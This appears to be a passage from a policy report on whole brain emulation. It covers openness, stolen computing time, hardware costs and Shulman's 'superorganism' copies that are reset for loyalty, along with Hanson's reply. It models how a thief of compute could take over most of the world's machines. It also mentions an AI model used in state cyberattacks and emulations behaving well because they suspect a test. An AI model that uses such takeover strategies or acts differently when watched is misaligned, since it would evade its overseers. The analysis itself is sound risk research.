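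The most awkward problem is that the two claims about timing are in tension. If scanning is finished first, neuroscience may well come last, and in that case breakthroughs are sudden and hardware has been accumulating. A world that had a thousand scans and lacked only one idea in neuroscience would have a diverse first population of emulations, but might have to deal with all of them in the same month. Eckersley and Sandberg describe this prediction as weaker than the one about speed and more dependent on the scenario. That seems right, and it is hard to see how a government could base a funding decision on it.

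### Why stolen computing time matters so much

The need for workers and good managers limits what people can do with more resources. Someone who seizes a factory still has to find workers, and a company with a billion dollars achieves little if its managers are bad. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that emulation could remove much of this limit. An emulation could make as many copies of itself as its resources allowed, and the copies would need less management because they would share a goal. A thousand times the resources could then give it a thousand times the capacity.

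Emulations live on computers, and each additional computer can run another worker. Someone who steals computing time therefore gains both population and labour, much as a conqueror does by taking land. The thief may even do better than the conqueror, because conquered people resist, while the thief can fill the stolen machines with loyal copies that help steal more.

An invented example shows how much depends on security. Ten holders each own 1,000 machines, and each machine runs one emulation. One holder, the aggressor, sets half of its emulations to stealing computing time from the other nine. Let M be the number of machines the aggressor owns, S the number it has stolen so far, a the share of its emulations that work as thieves, k the number of machines each thief captures in a month, and c the fraction of stolen machines that the owners recover in a month. A month later, the number of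 stolen machines is

(1 − c)S + ak(M + S)

Suppose first that the machines are fairly secure. Fifty thieves need a month to capture one machine, so k is 0.02, and the owners recover half of their missing machines each month. The aggressor captures ten machines in the first month, but its total levels off at about twenty. It would have gained more by putting its 500 thieves to ordinary work. The other nine holders still have more than 99% of their machines.

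Now suppose that the machines are insecure. Each thief captures one machine a month, and the owners recover only a tenth of their losses. The aggressor has 500 stolen machines after one month, 1,200 after two and nearly 5,500 after five. By then it controls almost two-thirds of all the machines in the world, although it began with a tenth. (The example leaves out counterattacks, and it ignores the fact that targets become scarcer towards the end.)

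The difference depends on whether ak is larger than c, meaning that stolen machines produce new thefts faster than owners can undo them. Defences don't have to prevent every theft, because detecting thefts and shutting them down quickly can make up for a good deal of weakness in prevention. If each thief in the insecure world still captured a machine a month but the owners recovered nine-tenths of their losses, the aggressor would level off at 1,250 stolen machines.

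The example also shows why openness could backfire. If a hobbyist with a single machine gets the code and a scan, they gain almost nothing in the secure world. In the insecure world, their holdings grow by about 40% a month and pass half of the world's machines after twenty-five months, compared with five months for the aggressor with a thousand times as many machines. Because theft compounds, a small start only delays the hobbyist, so even hobbyists with almost no hardware could become serious contenders when machines are easy to steal.

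Eckersley also warned in the interview that in such a world, emulations with reason to fear one another may have an incentive to strike first, and that such attacks could escalate in unexpected ways.

This analogy with conquest has limits. A simple human model would take 1 to 3 petabytes, so a thief would need the memory of more than 60,000 home computers with 16 gigabytes each to hold one mind, and the delays between them would make it run extremely slowly. Early thieves would therefore have to break into large data centres, which are fewer and better guarded. This is another reason to prefer emulation on slow hardware, since fewer machines would be worth stealing. An owner who knows about the theft and still controls the switch can also end it at once by turning off the machine.

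Wong (2024), in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, written for Carboncopies, expects a hostile emulation to give itself away through its extraordinary use of power and suspicious purchases of hardware. That may be true of someone who pays for the machines. But someone who steals computing time doesn't need to buy hardware, and the owners might not notice the extra power on their bill if the building was already expected to use a lot. Wong's argument therefore holds mainly when computing time is hard to steal, and in that case emulation is already comparatively safe.

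### Can computers be secured?

People have been stealing computing time for decades, usually to send spam or attack websites. The security paper *Computing Under Occupation* assumes that attack will improve faster than defence, leaving organised groups in control of a large share of all computers. If intruders can't be kept out, it suggests making the occupied machines less profitable to them. Emulation would make those machines more profitable. A hijacked computer that earns a few cents from spam today could one day run an emulation of a skilled worker who never has to be paid, and far more people would think it worth stealing.

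In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest in which seven automated systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task, and also found 18 real ones. AI systems have improved a good deal since. This is encouraging for defence, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws the defender wins once both sides can search thoroughly.

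But a repair protects only those who install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at known flaws in the firewalls and remote-access equipment at the edge of company networks. Organisations completely fixed only about 54% of them over the year, taking a median of 32 days. In the example above, an aggressor in the insecure world gained 500 machines in its first month. If tools for finding flaws become cheap for everybody but installing repairs still takes a month, attackers gain during that month, even if defenders are ahead by the end.

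Another approach is to prove that a program has no flaws of certain kinds. The usual example is seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system and keeps the other programs on a machine separate. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The proof took around twenty person-years for only about 9,000 lines of code, while the core of Linux has tens of millions. AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks, so the labour should be a much smaller obstacle than it was. But the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the specification is right, and it doesn't protect against an employee giving away a password.

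The large thefts of 2025 mostly bypassed the code. In February, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record, after compromising a supplier of its wallet software. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. In January, Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its paid AI service and resell that access. The sums were much smaller, but the group stole computing time that ran somebody else's artificial workers, which is probably the closest existing parallel to the crime that worried Eckersley and Sandberg.

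Attackers are also starting to use labour that can be copied. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Emulated attackers could likewise be copied, so a group could add more of them without further recruitment or training.

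Emulations might have to defend themselves against AI as well as one another. In a post on the forum of Orion's Arm, a shared science-fiction setting, stevebowers (2014) mentions the paper's scenario "The Attacker Always Wins". Computing power and non-human AI both arrive long before emulation in that setting, and the post suggests that this could make matters worse, because a very capable AI could fairly easily hack or enslave an emulation. A forum post about fiction is weak evidence, but the order of events it assumes now looks likely. If AI does come first, the security of emulations would depend on whether their owners had defensive AI as good as the attackers'.

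On the 2025 evidence, neither side has clearly won. Finding and fixing flaws both became much cheaper. That favours whoever acts on the results faster, and careful owners of a few large data centres can act faster than millions of small businesses. The worst losses came through suppliers and stolen credentials, which better code does little to prevent. The argument depends most on the share of the world's computing time that thieves control and how quickly owners get it back, and none of these figures measures either.

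Secure computing may already be possible but too inconvenient for people to adopt. Eckersley said in 2015 that engineers could already build computers encrypted at every level, but that in practice nobody did because such systems are less convenient to work with. Habits can change, though. After Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation published scorecards showing which companies encrypted their email traffic, and within about a year the share of mail providers that did so rose from a third to two-thirds. Eckersley thought the campaign had contributed to the increase. The essay *Uphold voluntarism* is more pessimistic and argues that today's software infrastructure can't be secured without rebuilding it. Programs need access to one another to be useful, it argues, and without the right design each new connection adds weaknesses that no one understands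 until it is too late. If so, securing emulations would require people to start replacing existing software long before the first emulation runs.

### What openness would add

If the machines are secure, open code makes it easier for rivals to start, so no company or government has emulation to itself. It also lets outsiders look for faults and hidden back doors in the program that runs everybody's mind, though this kind of inspection is unreliable. In 2024 someone slipped a back door into XZ Utils, a free compression tool used in many Linux systems, after spending years gaining its maintainer's trust. By luck, an engineer at Microsoft noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and investigated, and because the code was public, the engineer was able to find the back door before it had spread widely.

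Experience with security tools gives openness some support. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, quotes CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to CISA, security specialists generally think that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it harms them, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway. This is professional opinion, and it covers tools meant mainly to find or fix flaws. Emulation code has broader uses. It could supply defenders with workers, but it would supply attackers with the same workers, who could work on pathogens as easily as on software.

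The point that attackers will get the tools anyway matters more if computers are insecure, because a closed project would then have trouble keeping its code and scans secret. If the chance of theft were 20% each year, the chance of their staying secret for five years would be only about one in three. Closing the project would then delay the spread of emulation by a few years, and it might give the first copy to the most skilled thief while everyone else had neither emulations nor experience defending against them. Openness looks dangerous when computers are insecure, as the hobbyist example shows, but secrecy is also least effective then. Eckersley and Sandberg say only that openness "may actually be more dangerous" in this case, and their caution seems justified.

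Strong computer security could also protect people who abuse emulations. If nobody can break into a holder's machines, nobody can discover that the holder is torturing copies on them or has set a thousand copies to work on a weapon. Strong property rights in computing time prevent theft, but they don't restrict what owners do with their own computers. A law could require inspections, but the machines would then need a way in for inspectors, and anyone who obtained the inspectors' keys could use it too.

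### What the conclusion needs

Open code makes the world safer only if domination is a large part of the danger and mutual defence works well enough for holders to keep their own machines. The risk of independent failure must also be small, and computer security reduces only part of that risk, because it can keep machines from being stolen but can't prevent foolish edits or stop a holder who wants to do harm.

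The formula that combined accidents with takeovers gives a rough idea of how small each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe must be for openness to reduce the combined risk. If a sole holder still has a 30% chance of taking over, and openness raises the number of holders from one to a hundred, each holder's chance must be below about 0.36%. With a thousand holders, it must be below about 0.036%, or one in 2,800. Those numbers rest on an invented chance of takeover, but the pattern is general. Each tenfold increase in the number of holders requires each of them to be about ten times safer, while most of the benefit of extra rivals comes from the first ten or twenty. Open code does not itself keep the number of holders near twenty, though expensive hardware or a shortage of scans might do so for a while. That is a reason to decide separately whether to release code and whether to release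 scans.

Eckersley and Sandberg are tentative at almost every step. They give emulation only a "non-zero" chance of appearing within a century. They write that earlier emulation "appears" safer and that starting scanning early "may" be safer. They base their policy recommendation on merely suggestive arguments that computers might be securable, and they call the implication tentative. Eckersley was similarly careful about AI the following year. He told Open Philanthropy that more open development might prevent a small group from consolidating power, but that this would have to be weighed against any downsides.

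Even with that much caution, the recommendation may be too strong, because openness could raise the risk of catastrophe more if computers are insecure than it would lower it if they are secure. Suppose that openness lowers the risk by ten percentage points if computers are secure and raises it by twenty if they are not. Openness is then the better policy only if the chance that computers are secure is above two-thirds. If the two effects were equally large, the chance would only have to be above one half. An argument that computers might well be secure doesn't show that the chance is above two-thirds.

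The timing of a release also matters because nobody can undo it. If human emulation is two decades away, there will be far better evidence about computer security before anyone has a working mind to release, which favours waiting. The argument against waiting is that a closed project gets harder to open as it grows, especially if it is already ahead, and that outsiders need years to inspect such complicated software. One compromise would be to publish the tools for imaging, tracing and simulating small animals now, while a mistake would do limited harm, and to withhold the human code until there is a record of how often people steal the animal models and the computers that run them.

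## How many copies the world's computers could run

Even if anyone could download the emulation code and a person's finished brain database, few people could run them. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a cloud price at which storing the 3.5 petabytes of data would cost about $70,000 a month. Running the emulation at a useful speed would be harder, because the user would have to keep that data in fast memory spread over thousands of the chips that companies now use for AI.

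Estimates of the hardware needed to run one emulation range from about 15 chips to more than 40,000. At the high end, only a few very large organisations could run one, even if the code and scans were freely available.

### What one emulation needs

The memo starts from one of the more detailed models in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. That model has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the computer updates all of them 10,000 times for each second of brain activity. This takes 1.4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations a second, 98% of them for the synapses. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations of the kind needed each second, so the arithmetic alone would require about 200,000 of them.

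Moving the data would be harder still. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the chips read every synapse at every step, they must read 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second for each emulation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that the AI chips shipped by the five largest designers can together read about 7 × 10^19 bytes a second. All of those chips could run two emulations this way. Reusing data would reduce the amount read, but the memo still estimates that each emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips.

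Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nothing happens at a given synapse in more than 99.9% of the steps. A better program would leave the synapse alone until a signal arrives, then work out in one calculation how it has changed since the last signal. In theory this cuts the work on synapses several hundredfold. By the memo's estimate, the whole simulation would run only 10 to 50 times faster, because the neurons still need updating at every step and the chips are slow at fetching data scattered across their memory. Nobody has published a test of the method on close to this many chips.

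Memory then sets the limit, because even an idle synapse takes up space. An emulation that can learn has to store additional numbers for each synapse, and the memo puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes. The number of chips is

(synapses × bytes per synapse) / (memory per chip)

At about 20 bytes per synapse, the total is 3.5 petabytes, which would fill about 44,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The memo rounds this to 40,000 and treats it as the pessimistic case. Its central figure is 20,000 and its optimistic figure is 10,000, but both assume that builders can delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the emulation, which nobody has shown in a detailed brain model. The pessimistic figure therefore seems safer for planning. A brain with half its synapses deleted would also be a variant, and holders short of hardware would have the most reason to run one.

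Ordinary drives are too slow to replace fast memory. Even the better program has to move about 10^16 bytes a second to run in real time. A group with a hundred fast solid-state drives, each reading 10 gigabytes a second, could run the emulation at roughly one ten-thousandth of human speed, so an hour of thought would take more than a year.

At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The memo's full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Buying the chips at the H100's release price of $34,000 each, as given in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, would cost $680 million before the building and cables. The chips would need around 40 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 30,000 American homes, so an emulation would be fairly hard to hide.

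Such an emulation could not think much faster than a person. It advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and every chip must finish a step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the update alone. More chips would shorten the calculation, but at a hundred times human speed a single message between machines would use up the whole one-microsecond step.

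Even at five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's work costs $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. According to the memo, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculations, and these are less polished than the main text. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand, and it is correct. The weak points are the assumptions about pruning and how well thousands of chips would work together.

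### How many could run at once

The memo's chip numbers come from a forecast that put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that stock could run 2,000 emulations if it were used for nothing else, or 20 if emulations got 1% of it.

More recent figures barely change this. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the running stock grows that much during 2026, it will reach the equivalent of about 42 million H100s in December, enough for 2,100 emulations, or 21 if only 1% of the chips were used. Without pruning, it would be enough for about 1,050 emulations, or about 10 on 1% of the chips.

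These conversions are rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by how many 8-bit operations they can do, while an emulation mainly needs memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has 76% more memory, so about 25,000 H200s could hold what takes 44,000 H100s. The real number of emulations could easily be double the estimate but would still be in the thousands.

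Few organisations control those chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and since 2022 about 72% of new capacity has gone to the United States and 10% to China. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 20,000 chips per emulation, that was enough to run 87, while SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading AI developers covered, could have run about 30. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and a customer renting machines has little independent control over an emulation if the cloud company can switch it off.

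Export controls limit who can buy chips, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even the lowest figure is enough to run fourteen emulations.

Companies also have little commercial reason to run emulations on these chips. In the memo's comparison, the hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at the same time, so a company that wanted ordinary office work done would choose the AI. Scarce hardware does more to prevent mass use of emulations than to prevent a takeover, because a government that wanted thirty copies of one trusted security chief might not care about the price.

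### If a mind needs far less

The memo also cites a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. Fifteen H100s can perform that many. They would cost about $500,000 to buy. Renting them would cost about $30 an hour, which is less than many employees are paid. If each emulation needed only that much computing, the chips running at the end of 2026 could support about 2.8 million emulations instead of 2,100.

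That number doesn't account for memory. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, or one bit for every eighteen synapses in a human brain. If an emulation needs even one byte per synapse, it needs 170 terabytes, which takes about 2,100 chips no matter how little arithmetic it does. The world could then run about 20,000 emulations. To fit a person onto fifteen chips, builders would need a way to describe that person without storing data for each synapse.

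Such a description may exist. Much of the brain deals with balance, breathing and other functions that a mind in a computer could do without, and evolution had to build it from slow and unreliable parts. The memo considers distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to copy the behaviour of a larger system. Its author guesses that a distilled network could learn to predict an emulation's next few seconds with a reasonable amount of computing power, but is much less confident that the network would change its mind, form memories and age as the person would over several years. Testing that might require running the full emulation through years of experience.

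Carlsmith's estimate is about matching a brain's abilities, which a program could do without reproducing a particular person. Under the definitions at the start of this report, a distilled person would probably be a simulation. Someone who wants reliable soldiers or hackers might not mind that, but they would first need the full emulation, or help from someone who has it, to produce the training data. Someone with the emulation and 40,000 chips could therefore create a version that runs on fifteen chips, and publishing that version would be much more consequential than publishing the original.

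### The hardware overhang

All these numbers are for the computers of 2026, and nobody can run a human emulation on them because the science isn't ready. If the science takes another twenty years, there will be a large hardware overhang when the first emulation arrives, meaning far more computing power than one emulation needs.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined how such a wait might arise for AI. Several researchers had argued that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would arrive within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within two more. Shulman and Sandberg doubted that software would follow so reliably. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg pointed out that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not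 improved as radically. Some research has to happen in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand could do in ten. AI has advanced enormously since then, with the help of much more hardware, but neuroscience could still lag behind hardware.

Companies are now building tens of millions of chips to run AI, which gives emulation a second source of overhang that the 2010 argument did not depend on. If someone finished a working emulation tomorrow, its owner wouldn't have to wait for new computers, because a cloud company could switch existing machines from AI to emulation within days.

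In Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model, each run draws a level of biological detail, which fixes the number of operations C that an emulation needs, and a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion. It also draws a curve M(t) for the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, fitted to a random sample of historical data. Hardware is ready in the first year when

M(t) × B ≥ C

In the same run, serious work on scanning starts at a random date within 30 years and typically takes about another ten. Neuroscience gets a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. If T is the latest of the three dates, the number of emulations that a million dollars can run at that point is

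1,000,000 × M(T)/C

If hardware comes last, M(T) × B has only just reached C, so the number of emulations a million dollars can run is $1 million divided by the budget, or between 0.001 and 1. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, M has kept growing in the meantime, and in the most extreme tenth of those cases the number reaches 10^16, more than a million emulations for every person alive.

Half of the successful runs give dates between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% give dates before 2040. In a fifth of all runs, the hardware never becomes good enough. These results depend heavily on Sandberg's assumption that computing power will rise and then level off. With a curve that rises at a steady rate forever, the median date moves from 2064 to 2115, because the steady curve misses the faster progress after 2000. In that case, hardware usually comes last, and the overhang is mild.

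Sandberg is right to doubt the model's most extreme results. Its 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 covers 37 powers of ten, with an upper end of about 3 × 10^52 operations a second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of roughly 10^50 bits a second per kilogram of computer, so some runs must rely on machines that can't exist.

The model also leaves out memory. Sandberg assumed that storage would be sufficient many years before processing power was. That was reasonable for disks, but by the memo's figures it is wrong for the fast memory that a real-time emulation uses, since 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic but holding the synapses would take 40,000. Huge overhangs occur in the model mainly when emulating a brain takes surprisingly little arithmetic, but such an emulation might still need a great deal of memory.

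### Who could be a holder

By Sandberg's measure, a million dollars at the H100's release price buys enough computing power to run about 0.0015 of an emulation using the memo's central figure, and about two using Carlsmith's. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. If that continued until 2048, about when Schons expects a human emulation, a dollar would buy about 450 times as much computing power as it does today.

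| Assumption | Chips per emulation | Cost of chips now | Cost in 2048 | Copies on all AI chips, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses kept in detail | 40,000 | $1.4 billion | $3 million | 1,050 |
| Weak synapses deleted | 20,000 | $680 million | $1.5 million | 2,100 |
| One byte per synapse | 2,100 | $71 million | $160,000 | 20,000 |
| Carlsmith's estimate, ignoring memory | 15 | $510,000 | $1,100 | 2.8 million |

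The 2048 prices are probably too low for the rows where memory is the limit. Part of the past improvement came from using less precise numbers in arithmetic, which doesn't make memory cheaper. If the amount of memory a dollar buys doubled only every five years, the $680 million machine would still cost about $32 million in 2048.

If emulation came within a few years, perhaps because AI did most of the science, and needed at least 20,000 chips, its holders would be the big cloud companies, the United States, China and a few other states or firms willing to spend a billion dollars. Freely available code and brain scans would then lead to very few extra accidents and give the leading holder very few extra rivals. Criminals might also be able to afford a machine, since the thieves who robbed Bybit in 2025 took more than the most expensive one in the table would cost.

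If each synapse takes one byte, most governments, many universities and thousands of companies could afford to run an emulation today. If fifteen chips are enough, a small business could already afford one, and by 2048 almost anyone with a job in a rich country could too. Only control over the code and the scans could then limit how many people and organizations had emulations, because hardware would not.

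Someone who releases a scan when the machines needed to run it cost hundreds of millions of dollars might reasonably expect only a few holders at first. But the file would still be circulating twenty years later, when the same machine might cost as much as a house.

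## Many copies of one person

Because scans are so expensive, the cheapest way for a holder to build a workforce of a thousand emulations is to copy one good worker a thousand times. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what such copies could do if they acted as a superorganism, each willing to be deleted for the group's aims. Shulman argues that this would make them more productive than other emulations and harder to deter in war, but also very good at enforcing agreements.

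### Resetting to a saved state

Suppose a holder wants reliable guards. It trains one emulation, tests it, and saves its state while the emulation is rested, alert and loyal. It then starts one copy for each post. After an eight-hour shift, it deletes every copy and starts fresh ones from the same file. Over ten years of round-the-clock duty, a single post would have almost 11,000 occupants, and none would be more than eight hours older than the person the holder tested. A guard who served all ten years might come to sympathise with the prisoners, but a copy has only eight hours to do so, and its successor won't remember that shift. In principle, the method keeps a billion copies as close to the tested state as it keeps ten.

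The tests could be far more thorough than any a human recruit faces. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. Because fresh copies don't remember earlier tests, an examiner could offer a bribe to 10,000 of them and vary the wording each time. If they all refuse, the true acceptance rate for bribes of that kind is very probably below 3 in 10,000. But this covers only the temptations the examiner thought of, and the copies may behave well because they suspect a test. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy run by emulations, expects emulations to be especially loyal in unusual situations because they will suspect a test. Their suspicion helps the holder only while they can't tell a staged coup from a real one.

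Resetting also raises output, because people do their best work for only part of the day. An emulation that works 12 hours out of every 24, at an average of three-quarters of its peak pace, would do the equivalent of nine peak hours of work in 24 hours of computing time. A series of fresh copies, all started at the peak, could do 24 peak hours of work in the same time, about 2.7 times as much. Shulman thinks the gain could be severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, and Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three.

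Jobs that need memory are harder, because a fresh copy doesn't know what the last one learned. Shulman proposes letting a copy study the task, then saving its new state and starting the next copies from there. But that state includes experience the tested state lacked, so the holder must test it again or trust it a little less. Copies could also leave notes for their successors. If each eight-hour shift adds notes that take a minute to read, and nobody condenses them, after 480 shifts the reading fills the entire shift. A copy that turned against its holder could also use the notes to persuade its successors, which could defeat the purpose of resetting.

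The method also needs people who will accept deletion. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. A guard's situation is a little worse than the traveller's, because the replacement comes from an earlier state and lacks the guard's last eight hours. Shulman notes that on some views of identity, this is no worse than forgetting a night's drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Even if few people would accept deletion, a holder needs to find only one.

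Shulman describes copying saved states billions of times, which is far beyond present hardware. Today's AI chips could run about 2,100 emulations, which would be too few to watch every citizen but enough to fill the senior posts of an army or a secret police force.

### A war that kills nine in ten

Shulman gives the example of a contest between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. In one power, the inhabitants care mainly about their own lives. Each would face a 90% chance of death, so if they count being dead as zero, they would gain from attacking only if they valued victory more than ten times as much as peace. The other power is a superorganism. Losing 90% of its members wouldn't deter it, because it already deletes and replaces them every day and could run as many as before once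 it had built new hardware with the spoils of war.

How long the attacker takes to rebuild matters a great deal. If its economy shrinks to 10% of its former size, it has to double about 3.3 times to recover. Shulman draws on Hanson's work to suggest that an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, the attacker would recover in ten weeks. At 3% growth a year, roughly the pace of today's world economy, recovery would take 78 years. Copies can be restarted quickly, but retaliation would also destroy chip factories and power stations, which take longer to replace. Hanson accepts that emulations need not fear death in a war but expects them to fear the destruction it would cause.

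The example also leaves out biological humans. If a government staffed by copies had 300 million ordinary citizens, a war like this would kill 270 million of them, and the government would be undeterred only if it cared very little about them. A rival might also threaten something a superorganism does value, such as the archives that hold its saved states, although that would be hard if the archives were hidden on several continents. The example shows that a threat to kill individuals could become a much weaker deterrent, but not that a superorganism would be impossible to deter.

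### Police and treaty inspectors

The same uniform loyalty could help prevent catastrophes. Shulman suggests that a state could have one police copy for every resident. Such a force could stop people from developing weapons of mass destruction, enforce limits on copying and altering emulations, or protect a liberal democratic constitution. It might also intrude less than human police. Hanson describes police copies that search private information and report only the crimes they find. The holder of the information then deletes the copies, so nobody remembers what else they saw. But a uniform police force could just as easily maintain a permanent tyranny.

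Treaties are harder to enforce, because neither side trusts the other's police. Shulman considers two hostile states that want to restrict a dangerous technology, each governed by copies from its own lineage. Both contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which search for violations in both countries. The inspectors run inside a program that protects them from tampering, and it is open source so that either state can read the code. They jointly check the data they receive from cameras and other sensors, which makes it harder for a host to deceive them with false data. Every inspector has a separate way of alerting the outside world, so the host's copies can't silence the visitors. All messages are public and short, because a long one could contain a hidden code. The team returns to its saved state at regular intervals and forgets what it saw.

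The last two rules address a common obstacle to arms control, the risk that foreign inspectors may take military secrets home. A team that could send only a "yes" or "no" each day would send 365 bits in a year, about as much information as 46 letters of text. Hanson describes a similar but smaller device called a safe. When one emulation wants to convince another without revealing its evidence, a copy of each goes into a sealed system. The copies discuss the evidence freely, and the system outputs a single bit showing whether the second emulation's copy was convinced.

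Hardware is the weak point of these teams. Reading a program's code doesn't prove that the machine runs it faithfully. A host with secret control of the machine could block an alarm, or copy the visiting inspectors and interrogate the copies for as long as it liked. The two states could guard against a blocked alarm by agreeing that silence counts as an alarm. They could limit the damage from copying by sending inspectors who know no secrets, but the host would still learn how those inspectors think.

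If more states joined, Shulman argues, such arrangements could unite many superorganisms into a singleton. A lone superorganism might also create one by force. Shulman expects this to worsen one of Bostrom's two main worries about emulation, permanent rule by emulations with bad values. Tyrants have always depended on soldiers and officials who might change their minds, and copies that return to a saved state every evening have little chance to do so. Bostrom's other worry is unrestrained competition that gradually eliminates what humans value, and a singleton could prevent that.

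Shulman doesn't estimate which effect is larger, but suggests selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations so that any singleton they form has benevolent values. The advice is sensible if whoever controls those first emulations is benevolent too. In the online discussion *[link] Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one commenter suggested that a worldwide competition authority could break up any group that became too large. Someone who was evidently Shulman pointed out in reply that an authority strong enough to do this would itself be a singleton, and added that emulation probably won't arrive before other forms of AI, but that the paper explores what would follow if it did.

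### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in the October 2011 blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. One of his objections is that copies can cooperate without sharing values. People already do so through property rights, contracts and trade, and someone could even agree to a copy's terms before the copy exists, such as that it starts life with a fixed sum of money and ends when it can no longer pay for its computer. A society of emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop one lineage from robbing or enslaving another, and Hanson thinks applying the same rules within a lineage would take little extra effort.

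Keeping the copies' values the same, however, could make them worse at their work. Copies in different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If a holder keeps a single version and resets every copy to it, that version may be best on average but much worse at each task than a specialist, and innovation suffers. If the holder lets the copies adapt, their values may drift apart. Hanson also observes that evolution has already made humans good at working in loyal teams, so changing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Members of a team or firm tend to share values more than the inhabitants of a nation do. Hanson therefore expects loyal groups of emulations to be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason to expect one to cover the world.

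Hanson returns to the cost of resetting in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021). The writer Holden Karnofsky had suggested that rulers might stay in power for billions of years by resetting a digital society whenever it began to change. Hanson replies that this would be "crazy expensive", because people restored from generations ago would know only how to work with the equipment of their own time, and societies that kept learning would overtake those that reset. A commenter on the post, apparently Karnofsky, answers that rulers could reset the minds but keep the results of research.

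Hanson's objections are convincing for most of an economy but weaker for armies and police. Contracts depend on courts, and no court would enforce an agreement to stage a coup. Shared loyalty is most useful where the law can't help, as Shulman also says. Guard duty also changes slowly, so guards lose less than engineers do when they forget the past year. If 2% of a country's emulations were soldiers and police, and daily resets halved their output, the government could make up the difference by assigning another 2% of its emulations to the job. A nervous ruler might consider that a small sacrifice.

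A successful takeover would also remove the competition that makes resets a disadvantage. Hanson grants that a world government without rivals might sustain that disadvantage indefinitely, and he worries about that case. *The Age of Em* also predicts that strong central rulers will be more feasible among emulations, partly because they can put short-lived copies in positions of trust. Hanson has a good case that markets would not produce a worldwide superorganism on their own, but the case that a determined government couldn't build one is much weaker.

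### Choosing whom to scan first

Hanson forecasts that most wages will go to the thousand most productive lineages. A thousand lineages would provide plenty of variety, but at the scanning prices Schons expects, it could take a long time to reach that number, and the first generation of emulations might descend from one person or a handful.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) compares choosing the first person to upload to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have". It recommends someone compassionate who is not strongly motivated by power. The project would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65 and exclude people with serious brain injuries, violent convictions, or any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. Members of the research team and their relatives would also be ineligible,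 because they might feel pressure to volunteer. The Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA partly for this reason. Candidates would complete long questionnaires, and the most promising would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

They also want someone fairly passive who dislikes conflict. That might be reassuring in a single powerful emulation, but it could be a serious weakness in a police force of copies, because if the original tends to give way to an angry superior, every officer will too.

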